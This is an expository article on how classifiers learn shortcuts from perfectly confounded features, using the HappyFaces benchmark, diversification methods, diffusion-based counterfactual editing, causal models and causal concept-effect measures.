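# Constructed counterfactual inputs for finding out which feature a classifier uses

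## Features that always occur together in the training data

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a film review, one of a fixed set of labels. Developers usually train it on examples that people have labeled, adjusting it until its outputs match the labels. If two properties always occur together in those examples, a rule based on either one will match the labels equally well, so nobody can tell from the classifier's accuracy on them which rule it follows. A constructed counterfactual input is one that somebody has edited or generated to have one property without the other. The label the classifier gives it is evidence about which property the classifier uses.

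HappyFaces, an image benchmark from the company Aligned AI, is close to the simplest example of the problem. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled set, every smiling face carries the word HAPPY and every unsmiling face carries the word SAD. A classifier that responds only to the expression could fit these labels, and so could one that responds only to the text.

| | Word: HAPPY | Word: SAD |
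|---|---|---|
| **Smiling face** | In the labelled set. Expression classifier: happy. Text classifier: happy. | Not in the labelled set. Expression classifier: happy. Text classifier: sad. |
| **Unsmiling face** | Not in the labelled set. Expression classifier: sad. Text classifier: happy. | In the labelled set. Expression classifier: sad. Text classifier: sad. |

Suppose two features always occur together in the training data, and one classifier uses only the first while another uses only the second. The classifiers agree on every input that has both features or neither, and disagree only on inputs that have just one, which the data doesn't include. They therefore get the same score on the labelled set, possibly a perfect one, even though they respond to different features.

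A feature is any property of an input that a rule could depend on. Expression and text are both candidate features here because either could explain the labels. They are also confounded features because they occur together so regularly that we cannot distinguish them using the training data. A smiling face with the word SAD is a conflict input because its candidate features point to different labels. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) bases its formal definition of a shortcut on how a model performs on conflict inputs.

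The intended concept is the feature the designers want the classifier to use. A shortcut is any other feature that predicts the training labels. The images in HappyFaces don't determine which feature is which. Most people assume that the expression is the intended concept and the text is the shortcut, but if the designers had wanted a program that reads words in pictures, the smile would be the shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes the same point with photographs of waterbirds and landbirds, where the background is a shortcut only because the task is to classify the birds rather than their habitats.

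Real datasets acquire confounded features in two ways. Some pairings exist in the world, as waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do. Others come from how people collected the data, as when one photographer's signature appears on all the waterbird pictures and no others. The examples that researchers cite most come from medical images. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes a pneumonia detector that had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for instance by a metal token visible in the image, and that did far worse on scans from new hospitals. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) discusses a chest X-ray dataset in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already had a thin drain in the chest to treat it. A classifier that detects drains will do well on those images and badly on untreated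 patients, who most need a diagnosis.

In these medical cases the pairing is strong but probably not perfect. *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) calls such a correlation incomplete. Most existing remedies find the labelled examples that break the pattern and give them more weight in training. In HappyFaces the correlation is complete, so there are no such examples to reweight.

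### Why more of the same data does not help

Ten thousand more labelled images from the HappyFaces source would all fall in the same two cells. The images in a held-out test set, which developers set aside before training to check the result, would too. Such a set is good at exposing a classifier that has memorised its training examples, but it cannot expose a shortcut that works just as well on the held-out examples.

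Suppose two classifiers each misclassify at most a fraction ε of the inputs from some source. Wherever they disagree, at least one is wrong, so they can disagree on at most a fraction 2ε of those inputs. The more accurate both classifiers are, the less any test from that source can distinguish them, and at ε = 0 it cannot distinguish them at all. Lee and colleagues define the set of all classifiers whose average loss on the source is at most ε and conclude that source data alone give no sufficient reason to prefer one member to another.

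Geirhos and colleagues trained a plain three-layer network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. At least three features distinguished the two classes: shape, position, and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When the experimenters moved the objects around, its performance fell to random guessing, because it had learned the positions.

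*Concept extrapolation for hypothesis generation*, by Leask, Armstrong and Gorman, quotes an old and probably untrue story about the Pentagon. In the story, researchers took 200 photographs of woods, half of them with tanks, locked some away in a vault, and trained a network that sorted the pictures correctly. Its answers on a fresh set of photographs were random, because all the original tank pictures had been taken on cloudy days and all the others on sunny ones. The pictures in the vault had the same pattern, so testing on them could not have revealed the fault. Leask and colleagues recreated the problem with the weather reversed, using tanks on bright days and empty forest on dark ones. Their classifier separated the training images perfectly by using their brightness.

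Geirhos and colleagues deny that making a dataset some orders of magnitude larger makes shortcuts disappear, and later work supports them. *Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) points to shortcuts in models trained at the scale of ImageNet, a standard collection of more than a million labelled photographs, and investigates how shortcuts in large general-purpose training sets interfere with the models that people build on them. A larger collection does help if it is also more varied, but it has to include inputs from the empty cells, such as photographs of cows on beaches.

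### Using conflict inputs that happen to turn up

Unlabelled data are easy to collect and sometimes include the missing combinations. HappyFaces comes with a second, unlabelled set in which all four combinations of expression and text occur. The task is to use this set to produce one classifier for expression and one for text, without being told which combination each image shows. A method succeeds if both classifiers exceed 90% accuracy. An average of 75% means little, because two copies of a perfect text classifier would reach it on a balanced test set by scoring 100% on text and 50% on expression.

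*Diversify and Disambiguate* presents DivDis, an early method for this kind of problem. Lee and colleagues explain it with cows on grass and camels on sand. They train one network with a shared body and two output layers, or heads. Both heads are trained to predict the labels of the labelled images. On the unlabelled images, a second term in the training objective penalises mutual information between the heads, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's. One head can then learn to use the animal and the other the background. The method next selects the unlabelled images on which the heads disagree most, a person labels a few of them, and the head that gets those right is kept. In this example, one labelled picture of a cow in the desert would be enough to choose between the heads.

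The reason to penalise mutual information rather than reward disagreement is that a head that outputs the exact opposite of its partner disagrees with it on every input but still depends on the same feature. In HappyFaces, if the four combinations of expression and text are equally common, the mutual information is one bit between two text heads or between a text head and its inverse, and zero between an expression head and a text head.

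DivDis gave a large gain when the features were perfectly correlated in the labelled data. Lee and colleagues altered Waterbirds, a standard set of bird pictures, so that every labelled waterbird had water behind it and every labelled landbird had land. They scored each method by its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. DivDis reached 82.4%, compared with 34.8% for an ordinary ensemble of two networks. In another test, each image combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a car or truck, and digit and vehicle were perfectly paired in the labelled set. On images without this pairing, three existing methods did no better than chance, while DivDis got above 75% and needed only one label to identify its better head.

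All of this depends on the mix rate, which is the share of conflict inputs in the unlabelled set. Daniels and colleagues, two of whom work at Aligned AI, varied it from 10% to 100% across six datasets. DivDis did best at 50% and got worse on either side. Its penalty is a likely reason. At a mix rate of 10% with balanced labels, a perfect expression head and a perfect text head still share about half a bit of information, so the training objective pushes them away from the right answer. Daniels and colleagues' own method, ACE, trains the heads to disagree only on the inputs where they already disagree most. It works better when conflicts are rare, but it needs a lower bound on the mix rate and does badly if the bound is set too high. On HappyFaces, Aligned AI reported a score of 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%.

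At a mix rate of zero, the approach cannot separate the two features, because an expression head and a text head give the same output on every unlabelled image, just as two text heads would. If the objective still requires disagreement, the heads can disagree by learning something irrelevant, which Daniels and colleagues list among their method's basic limitations even when conflict inputs are present. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* found that adding more hypotheses, or heads, does not make up for the methods' dependence on the unlabelled data and on the choice of learning algorithm to pair with it.

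### Making the missing inputs

A developer may well face a mix rate of zero, because the only available data may come from the source that produced the confounding. Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues (2023) observe in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles* that suitable extra data are often hard to get. It would also be better to learn that a tank detector relies on brightness before anyone uses it in the field. Aligned AI says its ultimate aim for HappyFaces is a method that can detect the ambiguity from one image that the algorithm sees, or from a "hypothetical predicted image". This hints at another approach, which is to make an image of a smiling face with the word SAD if none appears in the data.

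For HappyFaces that takes a minute in a drawing program. Erase HAPPY, type SAD, and see which label comes back; the responses in all four cells together give a numerical measure of how much each feature counts. Few real confounded features come apart so easily. The main ways of making a constructed input are these:

- Compositing joins pieces of different inputs, like the digits and vehicles above, or a cow cut out of its meadow and pasted onto a beach.
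- Rendering draws the input with a graphics program, so that its author can set shape, colour and position separately.
- Style transfer repaints one image with the surface texture of another, which is how an image can have the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant.
- Text rewriting changes the words that carry one feature and keeps the rest, for instance by turning a favourable film review into an unfavourable one about the same film.
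- Generative editing gives an existing image to an image generator along with a request for one change, such as the same face without the smile.
- Sampling draws entirely new inputs from a generative model in the hope that some of them show combinations that the training data lack.

The first two methods give the maker the most control, but the results often look artificial. The last two can produce images that pass for photographs, but the maker has to trust that a model changed the right feature. Researchers already use these last two methods against shortcuts. *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models* (2026) lists diffusion-based editing among the remedies in computer vision, and Scimeca and colleagues sample their conflict inputs from a diffusion model.

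A diffusion model is an image generator that learns to remove noise. Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, describes such models, in combination with text models, as the foundation of many modern text-to-image systems. In training, a program takes a real image x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

As the step number t rises, α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and the image turns into noise. A neural network receives the noisy image, the step number and usually a caption, and learns to predict the noise. To generate an image, the program starts from pure noise and repeatedly removes a little of the predicted noise, guided at every step by any caption, until a picture remains. Many current systems do this on a compressed code for the image and decode it at the end.

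Editing uses the same machinery but starts from an existing picture. *On the Controllability-Fidelity Frontier in Diffusion Editing* (Hu, Yi and colleagues, 2026) sets out the simplest version, in which the program adds noise to the photograph, stopping before it becomes pure noise, and then removes the noise under a new caption, such as "a face with a neutral expression". Adding more noise permits bigger changes but loses more of the original. A mask can confine the edit to the mouth. Another version, called inversion, first works out which noise would have produced the photograph and then runs the generator from that noise with the new caption. Some recent editors skip the inversion step. *Instance-Specific Classifier-Free Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion/Flow-Based Editing* (2026) describes one, FlowEdit, which compares the direction the model would take under the old caption with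 the direction under the new one and moves the image along the difference.

None of these procedures uses a list of features to hold fixed. The model fills in whatever looks plausible given the caption and what is left of the original image. *SpotEdit* (2025) notes that plain noising and denoising often alters the whole image when the user wanted a local change. Newer editors use a written instruction to find the region to edit, so the user doesn't need to supply a mask.

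## What makes an input counterfactual

If a developer asks an image editor for "the same face without the smile", the request can mean three things, which lead to different images.

- Conditioning means selecting, from the images that already exist, those in which the person does not smile.
- A counterfactual about the world is the photograph that the camera would have taken if this person had not smiled. Anything that the smile would have caused changes too.
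- An intervention on the input starts from the finished photograph, changes the mouth and leaves every other pixel alone.

Conditioning doesn't help with HappyFaces, because every image of an unsmiling face in the labelled set also contains the word SAD. The other two readings are easy to confuse, and distinguishing them requires a causal model.

### Structural causal models and the do-operation

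A structural causal model has four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, variables that the model explains, one function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. Each function computes its variable from that variable's direct causes and some of the background variables. The operation do(X = x) replaces the function for X with the constant x and leaves the other functions unchanged.

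*Backtracking Counterfactuals*, by von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), has a small example:

$$X := U_X,\qquad Y := X + U_Y,\qquad Z := X + Y + U_Z$$

The background variables U are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Suppose we observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, and want to know what would have happened if Y had been 3. The standard calculation has three steps.

1. Abduction: work out the background values from the observation. Here they are U_X = 1, U_Y = 1 and U_Z = −1.
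2. Action: apply do(Y = 3).
3. Prediction: run the altered model with the same background values. X stays at 1 and Z rises to 3.

Conditioning gives a different answer. Among cases in which Y happens to be 3, X averages 1.5 and Z averages 4.5, because a high Y is usually a sign of a high X.

### The three readings in HappyFaces

The image is I := f(E, W, U_I), where E is the expression, W is the word, and U_I covers everything else, such as the person, the lighting and the typeface. The labelled images don't show how the expression and the word came to match. Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe three two-variable models that produce identical data, and each fits a possible history of the dataset. The last column of the table shows the result of applying do(E = unsmiling) to a smiling face with the word HAPPY.

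| How the pairing arose | Model | Had she not smiled |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators looked at the face and then wrote the word | E := U, W := E | Unsmiling, SAD |
| The photographer held up a word and people made a face to match | W := U, E := W | Unsmiling, HAPPY |
| A script fixed both in advance | E := U, W := U | Unsmiling, HAPPY |

If annotators wrote the words, the counterfactual photograph differs in both word and expression. The features are still confounded, so both classifiers will change their answer. In the other two cases, the result is a conflict input. A developer who wants the world counterfactual can't tell from the dataset which row is true, and so doesn't know whether that counterfactual should be a conflict input.

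An intervention on the input avoids the problem because it happens after the photograph is taken. In the causal model, it is do(E = unsmiling, W = HAPPY) with U_I unchanged, and it gives an unsmiling face with the word HAPPY in all three rows.

Testing a classifier requires this reading. The classifier receives only the finished image, so how the features came about can affect its output only through the pixels. The developer wants to know whether the output depends on the expression when the word stays the same, and an edit that lets the word change with the expression can't show that.

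The two readings sometimes produce the same input. If annotators wrote the words, only the image depends on the word, so do(W = SAD) leaves the smile in place and yields a conflict input on either reading. The readings produce different inputs when the target feature affects other features in the image.

Requiring every other pixel to stay the same is also too strict, since a smile lifts the cheeks and narrows the eyes. Whoever builds the input has to decide whether those changes are part of the target feature or off-target, and this choice can't be derived from a causal model.

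Research on image editing often aims at the world counterfactual instead. Pan and Bareinboim (2025), in *Counterfactual Image Editing with Disentangled Causal Latent Space*, consider a request to add rain to a picture of a woman in a sunny garden. By their theorem, a correct edit changes the weather, preserves whatever the weather does not affect, such as her age and pose, and changes whatever it does affect by the amount that the true causal model implies. The edited picture will therefore probably include an umbrella. They criticise editors that hold everything else constant, because those editors never add one. That criticism is fair if the aim is to show what a rainy day would have looked like, but testing whether a rain detector responds to rain or to umbrellas requires a picture of rain without an umbrella.

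### What images and labels cannot determine

Even a developer who does want the world counterfactual may be unable to get it from data. Pan and Bareinboim (2024), in *Counterfactual Image Editing*, proved two impossibility results about this. They start from four premises:

1. An unknown structural causal model produces some labelled features, such as age and hair colour, and then combines them with background variables to make the image. The background variables also account for unlabelled features such as wrinkles.
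2. Each labelled feature has finitely many possible values, and the image always shows which value it has.
3. The functions in the model can take any form.
4. The learner knows the joint distribution of images and labels exactly, as if from unlimited data, but has never observed the same scene both with and without a change.

The first result is that this knowledge almost never determines the distribution of counterfactual images, in the mathematical sense that the exceptions make up a negligible share of the possible models. A generator can therefore match the data perfectly and still be wrong about how a change of age would alter a particular face.

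The second result adds a fifth premise, that the learner has the causal diagram, which shows which features directly cause which others and which of them share hidden causes. The five premises still do not determine the distribution of counterfactual images.

Pan and Bareinboim illustrate both results with faces. In their true model, 20% of young people and 40% of old people have grey hair. Two independent random draws determine a person's hair colour, one that applies in youth and another in old age. If we change a young man without grey hair to be old, the second draw applies, so he has grey hair with probability 0.4.

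In a rival model, hair colour depends on the background variable that fixes a person's age, not on age itself. This model produces the same images and labels, because age and the background variable always match in the data. But an intervention on age does not change the background variable, so in this model the probability that this man turns grey is 0. Knowing the diagram rules this model out, since the diagram has an arrow from age to hair.

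It doesn't rule out a third model, in which 20% of people are grey at any age and each of the others has a 25% chance of being grey if old. The share of old people with grey hair is again 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4, and the arrows are the same as in the true model. But the probability that the young man without grey hair would be grey if he were old is 0.25 in this model.

A simple count shows how far such models can differ. Of 100 young men, 20 are grey, and 40 of the same 100 would be grey in old age. If all 20 grey men stay grey, the other 20 come from the 80 who aren't, so the probability that a young man who isn't grey would be grey in old age is 20/80 = 0.25. If none of the 20 stay grey, all 40 come from the 80, and the probability is 0.5. The second possibility is biologically absurd, but neither the labels nor the arrows rule it out.

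Unlabelled features are even harder. Suppose half of all people smile, whatever their age. In one model, each person smiles if a coin lands heads. In another, young people smile on heads and old people smile on tails. Both models fit the data and the causal diagram. But if an unsmiling young man is made old, he stays unsmiling in the first model and always smiles in the second.

### What a counterfactual-consistent editor guarantees

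Because the exact answer can't be determined, Pan and Bareinboim use a weaker requirement. The user chooses a care set, a list of labelled features whose behaviour matters. An estimator is counterfactual-consistent for that set if it reproduces the distribution of images and labels and if its counterfactual probabilities for the listed features fall within the tightest bounds that the labels and the diagram allow. With age, gender and hair colour in the care set, the man must stay male and his hair must turn grey with a probability between 0.25 and 0.5. Their theorem guarantees this for any generator that fits the data exactly and is consistent with the diagram. It doesn't guarantee the true value of 0.4 or restrict features outside the care set, such as the man's smile.

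They tested a generator built this way on coloured handwritten digits, some with a blue bar across the top. They had written the causal model themselves, so they knew the right answers. In one version, high digits tended to be red, but the digit didn't cause the colour. It did affect whether there was a bar. Turning a red 3 with a bar into a 6 should therefore keep the red and remove the bar at least 66% of the time. Over four runs their generator stayed within the bounds, and the three methods they compared it with did not. One of the three often changed the colour, reproducing a correlation in its training data, and another kept both the colour and the bar.

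That last method failed as a model of the world, but its output is the kind needed to test a classifier. To find out whether a classifier uses the digit or the bar, a developer needs a 6 that still has its bar. The same is true of age and hair colour. If an editor never adds grey hair when it ages a face, the probability of grey hair is 0, which is outside the permitted range, but an aged face with its original hair colour is what separates the two features. Counterfactual consistency is the wrong standard for this purpose unless the user explicitly fixes the second feature as well as the first.

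### Learned editors and edits made by hand

Both impossibility results concern what someone can infer from data. A person who edits an image by painting over the word HAPPY and typing SAD doesn't need to infer anything, because she specifies the new image herself. She can subtract one image from the other to check that only the pixels around the word have changed. Similarly, someone who wrote the program that renders an image can run it again with one setting changed.

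A learned editor that removes a smile has to redraw the cheeks, the eyes and any visible teeth. It learns how to do this from data that are consistent with many different rules. Constraining it to keep the labelled features fixed helps with those features, but it may still alter unlabelled ones, and more data of the same kind won't settle how it should treat them. Masking the pixels that show a word in the image is a partial remedy, because the editor then can't change the word, whatever it has learned about words and smiles. Hand editing has some of the same problem, since someone who paints a neutral mouth onto a smiling face also has to guess how the cheeks should look.

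De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025) show in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* that image counterfactuals have a unique answer under stronger assumptions. Their main case assumes that there are no hidden common causes and that the function that makes the image is monotone in its background variables, which roughly means that an edit preserves the order of individuals. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) still relies on strict monotonicity when there are no hidden common causes.

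In the hair example, such an assumption gives a unique but wrong answer. If order is preserved, everyone who is grey in youth stays grey, and the probability must be 0.25, but in Pan and Bareinboim's true model it is 0.4. The assumption seems sensible for hair, and nobody could detect the error from the data.

Another approach is to check an editor empirically. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) describes an editor built on a text-to-image diffusion model and tests whether reversing an edit recovers the original image, but notes that good recovery is no formal guarantee. In the model with the reversed coin toss, for example, making the man old changes his expression, and making him young again changes it back, so the original image returns perfectly even if the edit should never have touched his expression.

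### Changing earlier causes instead

An intervention (the do-operation) breaks a causal law by giving the target feature a new value regardless of its causes. Some philosophers prefer to keep the laws intact and suppose that earlier conditions were different. These are called backtracking counterfactuals, and von Kügelgen and colleagues gave a general definition of them within structural causal models.

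In the numerical example, Y := X + U_Y must still hold when Y is 3, so X or U_Y has to change. If only U_Y changes, X stays at 1 and Z is 3, as before. If only X changes, X becomes 2 and Z becomes 4. If both change by the same amount, X is 1.5 and Z is 3.5. There are infinitely many solutions, so the user has to supply a measure of how close each alternative is to what actually happened.

Backtracking counterfactuals are attractive for image work because they obey the laws that produced the data, and so tend to look plausible. But this also prevents them from separating confounded features. All three HappyFaces histories imply that E and W both equal U. Von Kügelgen and colleagues prove that models with the same solution for every background value have the same backtracking counterfactuals, so "had she not smiled" gives an unsmiling face with the word SAD in every row of the table. No backtracking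 counterfactual gives an unsmiling face with HAPPY. Von Kügelgen and colleagues make the same point about the law Y := X, under which no backtracking counterfactual can make X and Y differ.

*Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) gives an example of the mistake this can cause. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it. Suppose that in the closest alternative to what happened, neither throws. Then if Billy had not thrown, the bottle would not have shattered, so his throw counts as a cause even though his rock never hit anything. A backtracking test of a text classifier would go wrong in the same way. Removing the smile would also change the word, so the output would switch to sad and the classifier would appear to use the expression.

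Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Natural Counterfactuals With Necessary Backtracking*, allow backtracking (changing the causes of the target feature) only when it is needed. In their example, a bus brakes suddenly, causing Tom to fall and injure Jerry. To model what would have happened if Tom had stayed on his feet, an ordinary intervention keeps the sudden braking and has Tom stand through it, which may be physically impossible and is unlikely to occur in any data. Their method would have the bus slow down gradually instead. It searches for the smallest change to the target feature's causes that gives the target its new value and keeps the scenario above a chosen threshold of naturalness. A scenario is natural, roughly, if its values are common enough in the data.

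On HappyFaces, this method is less useful than an ordinary world counterfactual because it always produces an unsmiling face with SAD. If annotators wrote the words, the method can change the expression without backtracking, and the word changes as a result. If people posed to match a word, an unsmiling face under HAPPY has probability zero, so the method must change the word first. If a script fixed both, the method must change the script. In the last two cases, a plain do(E = unsmiling) would have separated the features by leaving the word as HAPPY.

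Any method that stays within the support of the training data has this limitation when the correlation is complete, because conflict inputs are by definition outside that support. If one annotator in a hundred had written the wrong word, the method could produce a conflict input, provided the user fixed both features and set the threshold low enough. But then the collected data would already contain conflict inputs. Hao and colleagues have a good reason for their constraint, because learned models often predict badly on inputs unlike their training data. It is a separate question whether this also makes a classifier's response to a conflict input less informative. They don't claim that natural counterfactuals are best for every purpose, and von Kügelgen and colleagues likewise present backtracking as a complement to intervention.

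### Counterfactual explanations

The word "counterfactual" has one more common use in machine learning. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to an input, found by search, that flips a given classifier's output. For a classifier c and an input x, the search looks for

$$x^* = \arg\min_{x'} d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad c(x') \neq c(x)$$

where d measures how far apart two inputs are. A bank's program might reject a loan application, for instance, and the search might find that it would have accepted the same application with an income $5,000 higher.

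Von Kügelgen and colleagues describe a dispute about what should happen to the other features. An influential 2017 proposal by Wachter and colleagues keeps them at their actual values. Some critics object that this ignores consequences, since a person who earns more will probably save more too. Others object that it can describe an applicant who could not exist. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest backtracking when the aim is to understand or contest a decision. Both objections matter to an applicant who wants advice, but they matter less to a developer who wants to know whether the program responds to income or to savings, because the developer has to change one and hold the other fixed.

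To construct a test input, the developer chooses a feature to change and then observes whether the classifier's output changes. A counterfactual explanation instead comes from searching for any change that flips the output. That change may involve several features at once, or scattered pixels that no person would call a feature. Because a successful search always ends in a flip, it can't show that a classifier ignores the smile. It can, however, turn up a candidate feature that nobody had thought of, which the developer can then test by changing that feature alone.

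## What it means for a classifier to use a feature

After making the two missing kinds of HappyFaces image, a developer can test a classifier on every combination of expression and word. The developer still has to interpret the results, because "the classifier uses the text" could mean that the text decides the label when the features conflict, that changing the word changes the classifier's score, that changing it often flips the label, or that the word affects the output only with certain expressions. A classifier can use the text in one of these senses without using it in all of them.

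### Four unknowns and two observed cells

Most classifiers compute a number, the score, and then turn it into a label. Suppose a positive score means happy and a negative one means sad. Write E = +1 for a smiling face and −1 for an unsmiling one, and T = +1 for the word HAPPY and −1 for SAD. If only these two features affect the score, it always has the form

$$s(E,T) = d + aE + bT + cET$$

Here a is the effect of the expression and b is the effect of the word. The constant d is a general bias towards one label, and c is an interaction, which makes the effect of the word depend on the expression.

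The labelled images give only two scores, d + a + b + c for smiling faces with HAPPY and d − a − b + c for unsmiling faces with SAD. Half the difference between them is a + b, and half their sum is c + d. More images of the same kind can't separate a from b or c from d. For example, if c = d = 0, a classifier that responds only to faces (a = 2, b = 0) and one that responds only to words (a = 0, b = 2) both give scores of 2 and −2.

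One kind of conflict input isn't enough to show which feature a classifier uses. Suppose a smiling face with the word SAD gets a score of 2. That score could come from a pure expression classifier (a = 2, the rest 0) or from a classifier with a = b = d = 1 and c = −1, which outputs happy if the image has either a smile or the word HAPPY. The two differ only on an unsmiling face with HAPPY, where the expression classifier gives −2 and the other gives 2.

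Scores from all four cells fix all four coefficients. With the sign of E first and the sign of T second,

$$a=\tfrac14(s_{++}+s_{+-}-s_{-+}-s_{--}),\qquad b=\tfrac14(s_{++}-s_{+-}+s_{-+}-s_{--})$$

$$c=\tfrac14(s_{++}-s_{+-}-s_{-+}+s_{--}),\qquad d=\tfrac14(s_{++}+s_{+-}+s_{-+}+s_{--})$$

Real images in one cell also differ in other ways, so in practice the developer would average the scores within each cell.

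The gap grows quickly with more features. If k two-valued features always coincide, the labelled data cover only 2 of the 2^k combinations, but the score has 2^k coefficients. For ten features, 1,022 of the 1,024 combinations are missing. Statisticians have the same problem when they run only some of the combinations in an experiment, and they call effects they can't tell apart "aliased". A common way to reduce the number of inputs needed is to assume that there are no interactions. Then k − 1 constructed inputs are enough, each with a different feature changed, because the labelled data already supply d and the total of the pulls. HappyFaces would need only one conflict input, but if that input were a smiling face with SAD, the either-or classifier would be mistaken for an expression classifier.

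### Winning a conflict and relying on a feature

We can compare the either-or classifier with two that have no interaction. One relies more on the expression, with a = 2 and b = 1. The other relies on both features almost equally, with a = 1.2 and b = 1.1.

| | Expression-led | Nearly even | Either-or |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling face with SAD | Happy (score 1) | Happy (0.1) | Happy (2) |
| Unsmiling face with HAPPY | Sad (−1) | Sad (−0.1) | Happy (2) |
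| Rise in score when SAD becomes HAPPY | 2 | 2.2 | 0 on smiling faces, 4 on unsmiling ones |
| Does changing the word flip the label? | Never | Never | Only on unsmiling faces |

The expression-led and nearly even classifiers both follow the expression on every conflict input, although the word has half the pull of the expression in the expression-led classifier and 92% of it in the nearly even one. Counting label flips also doesn't reveal this difference, since changing the word flips no labels in either classifier.

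That is true only while nothing else affects the score. Suppose the lighting adds 0.5 to the score of half the images in each cell and subtracts 0.5 from the rest. The expression-led classifier still follows the expression on all conflict inputs, but the nearly even one now follows the text on half of them, and changing the word flips its label half the time, even though the word affects the score as much as before. A developer who had recorded only which feature determined the label on conflict inputs would not have seen that the two classifiers could differ in this way.

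The size of a change also depends on the scale. If the score is the logarithm of the odds of "happy", changing the word moves it by similar amounts in these two classifiers, 2 and 2.2. But the probability of "happy" moves by 0.22 in the expression-led classifier and 0.38 in the nearly even one. Near 0 or 1, the probability changes little with the score, so a very confident classifier's probability may barely move even when its score moves a lot.

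### The concept effect

The concept effect is the average change in a classifier's output when one feature changes and the rest stays fixed. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, defined it for a feature C, a classifier f and images I that come from some generating process g:

$$\mathrm{CaCE}(C,f)=\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=1)]-\mathbb{E}_g[f(I)\mid do(C=0)]$$

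The definition assumes that one feature can change while the others stay the same. This assumption can fail if two features exclude each other.

Without the do-operations, the formula would compare images that have the feature with images that don't. In HappyFaces that comparison gives 2(a + b) for both the word and the expression, whatever the classifier does. Goyal and colleagues used simple drawings of a single bar to measure the error this can cause. The network had to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, and colour was correlated with orientation to varying degrees. The experimenters could redraw any bar in the other colour, so they knew the true effect of colour on the network's output, which ran from 0 to 1.

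| Red among horizontal bars | Red among vertical bars | True effect of colour | Plain comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 |
| 99% | 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 98% | 2% | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 |

In the top row, the network did not use colour, but the plain comparison still gave colour an effect of 0.21. In the bottom row, the plain comparison suggested that colour alone determined the network's output, when its true effect was a little over half the maximum.

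When a learned generator makes the edits, Goyal and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of something that should have none, such as a dummy feature assigned at random. On coloured digits, they measured an effect of 0.003. A large effect would suggest that the estimates are wrong, but a small one doesn't prove that they are right.

The average also depends on which inputs go into it. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, study reward models, which are programs that rate the answers of language models, and they distinguish three averages:

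- The average treatment effect covers all inputs.
- The effect on the treated covers only inputs that already have the feature.
- The effect on the untreated covers only inputs that lack it.

They warn that there is no reason to expect the three to agree. For the either-or classifier on the labelled HappyFaces images, the three differ widely. Every image with HAPPY also has a smile, so the word makes no difference to its score, and the effect on the treated is 0. Every image with SAD lacks a smile, so changing the word to HAPPY raises its score by 4. The average effect over all images is 2, the same as for the expression-led classifier. If the developer only replaced HAPPY with SAD, the either-or classifier would seem not to use the text.

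Opposite effects can also cancel. With a = 3, b = 0, c = 1 and d = −1, changing SAD to HAPPY raises the score of a smiling face by 2 and lowers the score of an unsmiling face by 2. The average effect is 0 even though the word affects every image.

Measuring effects on individual inputs would reveal this. In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) do so for texts such as job applicants' CVs. When they change one feature, they use a causal model to change the features it causes as well, and a language model then writes the new text. Their measure therefore includes the effects of those other features, whereas the concept effect defined above holds them fixed. By their measure, GPT-4o and some other language models responded very little to demographic features, and they think training to reduce bias may be the reason.

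### Counterfactual invariance

A stricter standard than a zero average requires that changing the feature never changes the output. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) write X(z) for the input that would have occurred if a feature Z had taken the value z, with all else fixed. They call a predictor counterfactually invariant to Z if it gives X(z) and X(z′) the same output for all values z and z′, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. A HappyFaces score is invariant to an edit of the word only if both b and c are 0.

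Veitch and colleagues wanted to train invariant predictors without counterfactual inputs, so they worked out what pattern an invariant predictor must show in ordinary data. They found that the pattern depends on how the data arose.

Suppose a program predicts a film's star rating from the text of a review, and its designers want it to ignore the genre. The reviewer's rating shapes the text. If fans of romantic comedies rate films generously, accurate predictions will be higher on average for romantic comedies, and nothing is wrong with that. The predictions should satisfy only a within-label condition, meaning that they are independent of genre among reviews with the same true rating.

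Now suppose the program predicts whether readers will vote a product review helpful, and should ignore whether the review is positive. Here the text comes before the votes. If books attract both happier reviews and more votes than clothes do, product type is a common cause of sentiment and votes. An invariant predictor's output must then be independent of sentiment across all reviews. If sentiment and votes are linked only because of how somebody selected the reviews, and sentiment does not itself affect the votes, the output must instead be independent of sentiment within each label, as before.

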